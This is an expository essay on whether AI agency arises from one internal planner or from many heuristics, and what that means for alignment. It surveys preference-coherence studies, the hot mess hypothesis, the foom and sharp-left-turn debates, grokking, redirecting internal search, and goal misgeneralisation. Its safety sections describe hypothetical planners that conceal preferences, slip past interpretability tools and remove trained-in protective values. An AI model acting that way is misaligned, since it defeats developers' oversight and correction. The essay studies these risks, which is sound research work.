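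The theorem does rule out one version of the heuristics view, in which a set of rules achieves a wide range of goals that take many steps while encoding almost nothing about how actions change the world. Herbert, the can-collecting robot, managed without such knowledge because it had practically one goal. But the theorem is compatible with heuristics that jointly encode a great deal about the world. The compression argument is still the best reason to expect a planner instead.

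### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for coherent preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They gave each model pairs of outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times and with the outcomes in both orders.

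They then looked for cycles like the one in the holiday example. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. The researchers also fitted a utility function in which each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

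where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models more than 60% of the time named the option they had assigned the highest utility. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

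Heuristics could also produce these results. Suppose a model judges outcomes much as the models in Nikankin and colleagues' study did arithmetic, with one rule adding points for lives saved, another for money and another for animals. Each outcome then has a total score, and choices based on total scores can never form a cycle. Cycles arise only if an outcome's score depends on what the model is comparing it with. A low rate of cycles is evidence against a strong dependence on the comparison, but it doesn't show that a single objective produces the scores.

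Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have similar preferences, and they suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, their results may partly reflect how well a model has absorbed the judgements that people commonly express.

### When the form of the question changes

The most widely discussed finding in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries using two rating scales. With a four-point scale that had no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, as in *Utility Engineering*. With a five-point scale that added a neutral middle option, it chose "No preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating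 exchange rates, so their experiment does not exactly replicate the earlier one.

They found similar effects when they gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and varied the answer format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In another experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters, and some of their apparent cultural preferences changed considerably when they had to give reasons before their rating.

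Mazeika and colleagues had done their own robustness checks. GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes stayed much the same when the questions were asked in seven languages, contained typing errors, used different labels for the options, or appeared in the middle of long prompts about software. But in all these checks the model had to choose one of two outcomes. Both groups' findings could therefore be correct, because the ranking may be stable when the model has to choose and vanish when it can decline.

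Even forced choices depend on some irrelevant details. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose whichever option was labelled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over both orders of the options makes this habit look like indifference. That is a sensible way to estimate preferences, but it hides some of the behaviour that the heuristics view predicts.

"No preference" is hard to reconcile with a ten-to-one exchange rate if both express the same objective. An agent that had the preference and concealed it would give these answers, but so would a model that had learned that a neutral reply is appropriate when asked about the value of human lives. The second explanation requires fewer assumptions. It also fits an observation by Mazeika and colleagues that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

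### Skills that models have but don't use

What a model states about hypothetical outcomes may have little to do with how it acts. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave models tasks to carry out and measured how fully they used the abilities they had. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average score, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. To estimate R*, the researchers test each of the necessary skills separately. Suppose that a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's skill at measuring blocks should allow 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.75. A clumsy model can therefore get full marks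 if it does its best.

The task used at most five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Every measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a careful model would measure each block several times. In harder versions, the models had to build two towers as close in height as possible. Some of these versions added distracting text from Wikipedia and a 20% chance that an action would go wrong.

Most of the models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Models often took too few measurements. Many models could estimate a block's height fairly well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step towards building a tower. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little.

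We would expect this if a model had many separate skills and only a weak general mechanism for combining them. Asking it to find a block's height would trigger a habit of measuring repeatedly, while asking it to build a tower would trigger other habits. But a planner that penalized each measurement might also stop early. The models' goal-directedness was also fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests a general tendency that separate skills alone wouldn't obviously produce.

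### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, proposed that entities tend to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. The first evidence for it was a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group generally judged it.

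Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea by splitting models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that answers 90 every time has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 90, 110, 100 and 120 on four attempts averages 105, so its squared bias is 25. Its variance is 125, so its mean squared error is 150. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and about 83% for the second. They expect a model that skilfully pursues the wrong goal to make errors that come mostly from bias.

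The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although about as accurate.

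The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even as a model improves. If bias² falls from 20 to 2 and variance falls from 20 to 8, total error drops by three-quarters, but variance's share of it rises from 50% to 80%.

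In an experiment that bears directly on mesa-optimisation, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. But the training data contained only the original optimiser's steps, so the models had no practice in recovering from their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning might give them that practice.

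Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that only a tiny fraction of all systems that change over time optimise a fixed objective, so a model is unlikely to become an optimiser without considerable effort. This is weak evidence about trained models because training doesn't pick systems at random. A system can also be dangerous or useful even if it optimises only approximately.

They predict that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The exception is badly specified training objectives, where they worry that bias would come to dominate. Another difficulty is that variance can come from ignorance. Even an agent with perfectly stable goals may answer a hard question differently each time if it doesn't know the answer. Some of the tests let the models express uncertainty,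 which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

*The Hot Mess of AI* appears to conflict with the findings of Mazeika and colleagues, who found more coherence in larger models. But Mazeika and colleagues mostly studied one-letter answers, while the clearest finding in *The Hot Mess of AI* concerns long sequences of reasoning and action. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still act incoherently while trying to bring one about. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again.

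### Telling the two views apart

The coherence arguments, the world-model theorem and the low rate of cyclic preferences fit both views, because a planner and a well-trained set of heuristics could each satisfy them. The sensitivity to answer formats and the neglected measurements give some support to the heuristics view. Explaining them with a single planner that has a fixed objective requires a further assumption, such as concealment or a penalty for effort. Arghal and colleagues' model also gives the heuristics view some support, because it fetched a key it had no use for. All of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, so it may not apply to the strongest current systems.

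Error-incoherence is evidence that a model does not steadily pursue one goal over long tasks, but a noisy planner and a set of competing heuristics could produce the same amount of variance. The pattern of errors would better distinguish them, because heuristics respond to cues, so a given cue should lead to much the same mistake each time. On the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues changed both the random seed and the worked examples in the prompt between attempts, and counted all the resulting differences as variance. If much of that variance disappeared when the examples stayed the same, the model would be reacting consistently to details that ought not to matter. If it remained, random error would be the more likely cause.

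Another test could use money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent with what it started with, but less money. Training discourages circular behaviour where it reduces reward, so a model that relied on many heuristics could behave coherently in familiar situations and still lose money this way in unfamiliar ones. An agent that ranked outcomes with a single explicit objective should avoid this in both, provided that it understood the trades.

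## Whether agency arrives gradually or at a threshold

Tests of coherence describe a model at one moment, so they don't show how a system that fails them might turn into one that passes, or whether anyone would notice the change. People who think agency comes from a single general algorithm often expect it to arrive at a threshold, since the algorithm must exist before it can do anything, while those who think it comes from many heuristics usually expect it to build up slowly. Neither expectation strictly follows, because heuristics can accumulate quickly and a general algorithm can take a long time to become useful.

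### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". They later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that develops tools for building better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and compared UberTool with a real case. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, Engelbart's team should have left everyone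 else behind. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools had apparently not made it radically productive even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that, besides key insights, most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that competitors also differ in how quickly they can use their output to improve themselves. He thought this largely explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A mouse helps an engineer work faster but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improved its own design would also get better at designing.

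In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson describes the disputed scenario, in which a research team discovers a powerful insight about architecture, the overall design of an AI system, and builds an AI around it. The AI finds further insights faster than the combined efforts of all the teams that share their results, and rebuilds itself each time. Eventually it thinks well enough to acquire the world's vast stock of specific knowledge faster than anyone else, despite starting with almost none. Hanson thought the stock of knowledge mattered more than the architecture. A comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his praise for Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to give a computer a large body of everyday knowledge. According to Hanson, Lenat had learned from an earlier program that "architecture is overrated" and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

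Language models have given each side some support. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, but engineers have since come much closer this way than he expected. Yudkowsky has written that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued in the debate. But these models depend heavily on human writing, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to many small improvements.

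The debate was mainly about how fast progress would be and how much of it one project could capture, which are separate questions from what mechanism an AI would contain. Progress could be fast with only heuristics if AI systems produced and shared them in bulk. Hanson accepted that tools had sometimes improved one another quickly enough to change the growth rate of the world economy, though no more than three times in history. A single general algorithm could also bring slow progress if it needed years of data before it became useful.

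### From reflexes to a planner

Although Thane Ruthenis argues that generality is all or nothing, he has also described how a planner might grow out of heuristics in small steps. In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, which he calls "highly speculative", he imagines a network that trains on platform games:

1. The network starts with reflexes, such as jumping when a projectile approaches.
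2. The height of a jump varies between levels, so the network learns to test it and adjust its movements in a fixed way.
3. Abilities combine. In some levels a jump also fires a shot, so the character shouldn't jump near a fragile vase or under a spiked ceiling. Ten abilities have 1,013 possible combinations and twenty have over a million, so the network can't store a response to each. It has to adjust its own rules, and for that it needs an internal standard of success.
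4. Trying things out can break the vase or kill the character, so the network learns to rehearse in a crude world model.
5. The world model becomes detailed enough to represent the level the character is actually in. The network can now simulate sequences of actions and choose one that achieves its aim.

Heuristics still determine most decisions at this point. Training then shifts influence towards whichever part proves more useful, which Ruthenis expects to be the planner. The planner takes the system into unfamiliar situations, where it does much better than the heuristics, so training increases its influence further until it controls the network. Ruthenis allows that several small planners might appear in different places and compete until one wins or they merge.

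If this is right, the two camps are describing the same network at different stages of development. Even the finished planner consists of what Ruthenis calls "meta-heuristics", rules for building world models and for making better rules. He admits that the observation is in some sense trivial, but it makes the step from heuristics to planning seem less mysterious.

Researchers have found networks that resemble single stages of this path. The bandit networks adjusted their behaviour in response to results while their weights were frozen, and the Sokoban agent formed plans for the puzzle it was given. Leela's chess network looks ahead, but a preference for safe play can override what the look-ahead finds, much as Ruthenis would expect of an early-stage planner. However, these networks learned different tasks, and no experiment followed one network through all the stages.

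The planner's takeover is the most doubtful step. The feedback loop works only if the network's own actions affect what it trains on. They do in a platform game, but a language model trained to predict a fixed collection of text cannot shift its training towards passages where planning would help. Reinforcement learning on long tasks gives a model more influence over its training data, although developers still choose the tasks. If most of those tasks reward familiar responses, a planner could remain a minor component indefinitely.

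### When the effects would show

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis separates the moment when a general mechanism forms from the later moment when its effects become obvious. People had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built civilisations. He says a new general mechanism in an AI might also have little effect at first, because it has little computing power, the system seldom uses it, heuristics often override it, or the system cannot yet direct it well. Most of the system's behaviour would still come from heuristics, and an observer would probably not notice the change.

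Ruthenis expects this interval to be brief, partly because of what he calls an "agency overhang". In 2023 he thought that developers did not really train language models to pursue goals and perhaps did not know how. Yet the models were already so capable that, if they had no general mechanism, their instincts must be far more advanced than any animal's. Once developers learned how to encourage general intelligence even slightly, it would form inside a network with far more computing power and knowledge than it needed. It might then go from weak to strongly superhuman within a few steps of one training run.

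Developers have since trained language models to reason at length and carry out long tasks, and the models' abilities have improved quickly, but over a series of models. This counts somewhat against a severe overhang. Ruthenis could reply that the new training has only added more heuristics, but then it is hard to know in advance what training would count as a test. The overhang argument also assumes that the planner could use the rest of the network's knowledge as soon as the planner formed. The first planner in a language model might be able to use only knowledge stored in a suitable form, and connecting the rest might take much more training.

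### A threshold with gradual causes

Rohin Shah agrees with Ruthenis that a system either can or cannot learn to deal with any environment. But he thinks this depends on quantities that change fairly continuously, such as how complex and general the system's heuristics are, and that a system becomes universal when these quantities pass a certain level. He doesn't expect a sudden jump in ability at that level, and he considered it plausible that the language models of the time had already passed it. The regression experiments also showed a smooth change in performance together with a threshold in the number of training tasks.

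Ruthenis replied that the threshold matters because a universal system can sustain its own progress. Before the threshold, something outside the system, such as gradient descent or experimental results, has to correct its heuristics. After it, the system can invent a concept, work out how to use it, and build further concepts from it. Shah agreed that this would create a new feedback loop, but pointed out that others already exist, such as AI systems helping researchers build better AI systems. He saw no clear reason why the new loop should be much more powerful than the existing ones.

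A simple model shows what they disagree about. Let C be a system's capability. Below the threshold, outside correction increases it at a constant rate a. Above the threshold, the system's own work adds an amount proportional to its capability:

rate of growth = a + bC.

Suppose capability grows at a base rate, a, of 10 units a month, and that above a threshold of 100 units, feedback adds b times current capability to that rate. Crossing the threshold then causes a jump in the growth rate but not in capability itself. If b is 0.05 per month, the rate rises from 10 to 15, and after a year the system has about 350 units instead of the 220 it would have had without feedback. If b is 0.5, the rate rises to 60, and after a year the system has about 48,000. The threshold is the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the strength of the feedback.

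Ruthenis expects b to be large because thinking is faster than experimenting. He argues that existing scientific data probably already contain enough evidence for many undiscovered laws and technologies. Programs that predict how proteins fold, for example, have found better methods than people did. This is good evidence that data can contain more than people have extracted from them, but weaker evidence for self-sustaining progress, because those programs learned by comparing their predictions with known protein structures. A universal system would supposedly no longer need that kind of outside correction.

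### What happened to people

The usual precedent for a threshold is human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew over a long period, and then people went from stone tools to Moon landings in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, expects AI to go through a *sharp left turn*, in which a system suddenly generalises well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, probably without being trained specifically for its most skilled feats.

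Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that people advanced suddenly because of a peculiarity of evolution, which passes on genetic changes but almost nothing that an animal learns during its life. He estimates conservatively that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in the 20-year generation that evolution needs for a single step. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge accumulates roughly 100,000 times faster than it could through evolution. In his account, ancestral brains had been improving smoothly, but this mattered little until people could pass on what they knew.

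Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of running and deleting billions of steps of learning between small changes to the design. They often train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the earlier work would not help much. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, for example, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest. Pope still considers fast progress possible, either because AI systems contribute to AI research or because they gather new training data for themselves. He expects both to produce smaller leaps than culture did.

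*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, an essay about how a planner might form suddenly, also suggests that culture made the difference, but draws the opposite lesson. It compares a person from 100,000 years ago who grew up in the modern world with a modern person who grew up back then. If the first would be better at solving unfamiliar physical puzzles, human brains had a great deal of unused potential until culture released it. An AI system might have similar potential that a new planner could release. Pope would answer that the human example doesn't identify the wasted resource in AI training, which one has to do before predicting its release.

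Steven Byrnes reviews this dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training and offers a different one. A designer called Ev builds human beings 100,000 years ago, with a learning algorithm and innate drives, and then leaves them alone. When she returns today, their brains are much the same and nobody has given them new training data, but they have invented mathematics, nuclear weapons and video games. In contrast, when one language model is better than the last, it is because people changed the design, data or training.

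Byrnes says this kind of progress needs three things: producing and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and continually building on them. He thinks Pope explains only the first. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. The game-playing program AlphaZero also improved without outside data, but the rules of the game determined who had won. Proof-checking software can provide a similar test in mathematics, but nothing similar exists for economics or for running a business. People make progress in those fields partly by judging whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know, and this judgement can itself improve.

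When Byrnes wrote his review, he thought that no publicly available model could significantly select and accumulate ideas. A model could reject a bad idea during a conversation, but this did not permanently change what it knew. Pope describes a similar bottleneck in animals, although Pope's argument is about training and this loss happens during use. A model that could keep what it learned in each conversation might therefore improve quickly, even without a new planning mechanism. The size of the improvement would depend on how much useful information it could learn from conversations.

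The mathematical results that Genewein and colleagues describe make Byrnes's assessment look dated in at least one field. But a computer can check the proofs of many of those results, so mathematics is the field where outside judgement is easiest to supply. The results are weaker evidence about whether a model could develop, for example, a sound economic theory by itself.

Byrnes considers the objection that people are not much good at this either, since fields without a reliable outside check often make little progress. He sees some truth in it, but notes that some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement, so an AI's progress need not depend only on how much new data it collects. This is a good reply to Pope, though it leaves open how far judgement can go without new data.

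Byrnes would bet on a transition taking longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. His argument is about an ability, which a large set of learned habits for checking and revising ideas might produce. He doesn't claim that it requires a single planner.

### Grokking

Small networks provide the clearest examples of sudden change during training. In January 2022 a team at OpenAI described one such change, called *grokking*, in networks trained on tasks such as division in arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. The networks memorised nearly all the training examples but did badly on unseen ones. Further training seemed to do nothing for a long time, and then performance on the unseen examples improved sharply.

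*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* summarises an explanation by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, who worked out the algorithm that such a network ends up using. The algorithm uses the discrete Fourier transform to convert numbers into waves of different frequencies. The network memorises first because it can get better at memorising one small change at a time, while the general method achieves little until several parts work together. Once further memorisation would barely improve the network's performance, a mild pressure towards simplicity, such as weight decay, begins to favour the general method, which eventually replaces the memorised answers.

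A commenter on the essay mentions a toy model in which the solution is the product of several parts. Consider a simple case with two parts, of strengths a and b, where the network succeeds when ab = 1. If the error is ½(1 − ab)², gradient descent changes them at these rates:

a grows at b(1 − ab), and b grows at a(1 − ab).

Each part therefore grows slowly while the other is small. Suppose both start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.01. Each then grows by about 1% per step. After 230 steps, both have increased tenfold to about 0.1, but their product is only about 0.01. The product reaches 0.1 after roughly 350 steps and 0.9 after roughly 570. Someone who looked only at the output would see almost no change for a long time and then rapid improvement, even though a and b had been growing steadily from the beginning.

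Ruthenis suggests that the arrival of general intelligence might be the most extreme case of grokking, with a long build-up that nobody notices from outside. *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* uses the compression argument to describe how this could happen, and adds that a planner could take over gradually. At first it could handle only the situations where its choices match the memorised responses, provided that the planner and the rule for when to use it are together shorter than those responses. A better planner would match them in more situations and gain more control.

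There are good reasons not to apply the evidence on grokking directly to language models. The same commenter thinks grokking occurs in setups too different from language-model training to supply the mechanism that the essay's argument requires. He also cites a study in which networks often generalised immediately on these tasks when researchers limited the size of their weights. So the long delay comes partly from how researchers set up the networks, and general methods don't have to arrive late.

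Language models can change abruptly during training. Researchers at Anthropic found that models develop *induction heads*, circuits that find earlier occurrences of the current word and attend to what followed them. These circuits help with in-context learning and appear at the same time as a marked drop in the model's errors. But an induction head follows a very simple rule, so a sudden improvement can come from a new heuristic as well as from a new planner.

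*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* contains an example that illustrates this, though that isn't the example's purpose. A hypothetical network learns to predict the night sky, first by memorising the paths of planets, then with epicycles, and finally with Kepler's laws. The network improves suddenly twice, and after the second time it can predict the motion of planets in solar systems it has never seen. Its method is now much more general, but it still has no goals and never compares plans.

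### What scores can hide

Some researchers have reported *emergent abilities*, which small language models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. Others have replied that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. For example, if a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, then the model completes the task with probability p¹⁰. Another common measure of progress is the task length at which the model fails half the time, which in this example is log(0.5) / log(p) steps.

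| Accuracy on each step | Success on a ten-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 70% | 3% | 2 |
| 80% | 11% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 |

In the second column, a smooth improvement in accuracy on each step looks like the sudden arrival of an ability. In the third, it looks like explosive growth, most of which comes after the second column has nearly reached its maximum. All three columns describe the same model, and the calculation would be the same whether the model planned each step or followed a rule. The example assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. A model would do better if it corrected its mistakes or could split a long task into independent parts.

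Some sudden abilities are real. If a model has to copy a ten-digit account number, getting nine digits right is no use, so the strict score measures what matters. In grokking, the network does replace one method with another. The argument about scoring shows only that a jump in a score is poor evidence of a jump inside the network.

Sudden changes can also be mistaken for gradual progress. Nanda and Lieberum speculate that large models are grokking something almost all the time and that their smooth overall progress is the sum of many sudden changes. If a model acquired 1,000 skills abruptly but at different times, and a test covered them all equally, each would raise the score by only 0.1 points out of 100. Weak general planning could be one of these skills, and its arrival would look like any other small improvement.

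A planner's gradual improvement can look sudden or smooth, depending on the test. In the robot example, the shortest route around the wall took 8 moves, so a planner would not find it until it could search 8 moves ahead. A test made up only of routes that long would show a jump from failure to success. On a test with routes of many different lengths, the same planner's score would rise steadily with each extra move it could search ahead. A score can also jump without any change to the network, for example if engineers give the model better software for keeping notes.

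Researchers would have to examine a network repeatedly during training to find out when a planner forms. Bush and colleagues could do something like this with the Sokoban agent because the game has only a few kinds of move, so they knew roughly what a plan would look like inside the network. Nobody knows what to look for in a language model that might plan for almost any goal. If Ruthenis is right about timing, the first version of its planner would also hardly affect the model's behaviour.

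## What each view implies for danger and for safety work

If a planner can form inside a network long before it has much effect on behaviour, developers might spend years making the network safe without ever working on the planner, the part that matters most. On the many-heuristics view, a system could still become dangerous, but not through a hidden planner taking over.

### Lessons from weak systems

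In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues that experiments on a system whose general component is still weak mostly teach researchers how to control heuristics. He says these experiments will make methods that ignore the general component look effective and those that target it look like a poor use of money.

For example, suppose the planner causes 2% of a model's harmful actions and heuristics cause the rest. One safety method prevents 95% of the harm from heuristics and none from the planner, so it prevents about 93% of the total. A second method does the reverse and prevents about 2%. Any sensible developer would choose the first. But if the planner later causes 80% of the harm, the first method will prevent only 19% of the total, while the second would have prevented 76%.

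Ruthenis expects several kinds of safety work to fail in this way. Researchers might learn to recognise the circuits that are active when a model deceives someone, but a general planner could reach the same result by new reasoning that doesn't use them. If engineers removed a model's knowledge of some dangerous subject, the planner might work it out again. Developers might also train in a strong tendency to protect people (a shard, in shard theory's terms). The system would then resist the kinds of harm it had learned to recognise, but the tendency might not activate once the system had developed new ways of thinking about the world. The planner might even remove the tendency, much as a person can remove a phobia with exposure therapy. Ruthenis claims that nobody could reliably predict which good values would survive, not that they would certainly disappear.

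He applies the same reasoning to plans for weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, since the weaker systems could not keep up with concepts that the stronger ones invent. He proposes detecting the general component as it forms, stopping the training, and experimenting on the system while it is still weak. He acknowledges that this would need much better tools for examining networks than anyone had, and that even the weak system might be very dangerous.

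The argument only works if there is a distinct component whose influence grows later. One commenter on the post thought AI systems might already have crossed the threshold for generality, in which case developers can learn from the systems they have. He also noted that planning, strategic games and language each once seemed to require a general core, and that AI researchers managed all three without one.

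Rohin Shah, who doubts that general intelligence is all or nothing, asked why researchers could not test for it directly. They could remove all mention of some field, such as complexity theory, from the training data, and see whether the model could invent the field when given the problems that first motivated it. Ruthenis had considered a similar test, in which a model trained on everything known up to some date tries to make the discoveries of the following years. If the period is short, the model might succeed just by combining existing ideas from distant subjects. If the period is long, most people would fail too, so only a system that was already dangerous could pass. Such a test could still be informative without being decisive, because if a model reinvented a whole field, it would be much harder to argue that it had only heuristics.

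### Redirecting the search

A single general planner would also offer an opportunity, because engineers might be able to make the whole system safer by changing what the planner aims at. John Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Engineers would

1. find the network's internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends;
2. find the search process inside the network;
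3. rewire the search process so that it aims at that concept.

Hubinger and colleagues worried that training leaves a network with an objective that nobody chose. Wentworth's method would avoid this by letting engineers set the objective directly, though they would still have to choose a good one. He would not want to try it on a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that engineers would have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, starting when it was only partly formed.

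The method requires the network to represent the chosen goal in a form that people can identify. *The pointer resolution problem* objects that a network might have concepts of the things people care about, but these concepts could be very fuzzy. The network's own intentions might be especially hard to find, because researchers cannot show it a picture of an intention and see which neurons respond.

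The method also requires a search process that accepts different goals. Shah thought the systems we should worry about probably wouldn't have one. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of its skill would lie in whatever proposed those plans. Suppose a travel program always proposes ten beach hotels and picks the cheapest. If an engineer changes the criterion to the best mountain view, the program will still book a beach hotel.

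Another reader made a similar point about the chess engine Stockfish, which searches quickly because it has learned to judge which positions lead to a win. If its goal changed to having as many pawns as possible, those judgements would be of little use and it would need new ones. Wentworth replied to Shah, as he had argued against Vendrov, that many heuristics depend on the environment but not on the goal. As evidence that people can direct their planning towards very different goals, he described a colleague who, within a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and set a website's moderation policies. Wentworth would redirect only the outermost search, so that the system could still set its own subgoals.

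Shah accepted that a network could be built like this and that the method might then work, though he still expected search to play a smaller role. He preferred methods that remain useful when researchers understand only a little of a network. For example, in a debate between two AI systems, one might be able to point out that the other is thinking about how to make pathogens, even if nobody has found a search process in either.

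The networks researchers have examined give Wentworth's proposal limited support. For example, redirecting the look-ahead in Leela's chess network would not fully control its moves, because a preference for safe play sometimes overrides the look-ahead.

Wentworth suggests that if the proposal fails because networks contain no such search, those networks might not be very dangerous.

### A lander that follows the colour red

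Matthew Barnett disputes this in *Malign generalization without internal search*. He imagines training an agent to land a spacecraft on the Moon in a simple simulation. Two flags mark the landing pad, and during training the pad is also always red. The agent learns three rules:

- If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%.
- If red ground is to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right at 45%.
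- If red ground is directly below, run both at 35%.

If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will steer competently into the crater without comparing plans or representing an objective. Barnett adds that the lander has correctly identified where the red ground is, so it isn't making a factual mistake that more information would correct.

Three rules for a lander pose no threat, so Barnett extends the example. A more capable agent could have the same structure but choose among much more powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or finds the fastest route to Paris. Some of these would run their own searches. But the error would still come from the outer rules that decide when to use each subroutine, and examining the searches would not reveal it.

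Evan Hubinger replied that this was still optimisation, with an objective that changes with the situation. He thought simple rules for switching between objectives would be fairly easy to find and understand. He was more worried about a system whose objective and planning keep changing each other, as seems to happen in people. He also thought, though without much confidence, that a system would need optimisation to be robust enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered that by this standard even a calculator maximises an objective, and that a tool built to find one well-defined objective could miss what matters in such a system.

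Shah agreed with Barnett that a powerful agent could follow heuristics rather than search, but noted that the argument had not convinced people with different intuitions. Barnett seems to have shown that a system can competently pursue the wrong outcome without search. His example is weaker evidence that such a system could be very dangerous, because once the subroutines can search, much of the system's power comes from them. A safety researcher would then need to inspect both the subroutines and the rules that call them.

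### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments have produced real agents that behave much like the lander. This behaviour is called *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent in a new situation competently pursues an outcome other than the one its training was meant to instil. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

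Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that picked at random among three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than wanting the coin some of the time. In one level, it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it with the coin in plain view behind the agent. Armstrong and colleagues report that their method raised the success rate to 71.70% after a person had chosen between two possible goals, but the method is proprietary, so the result is harder for others to check.

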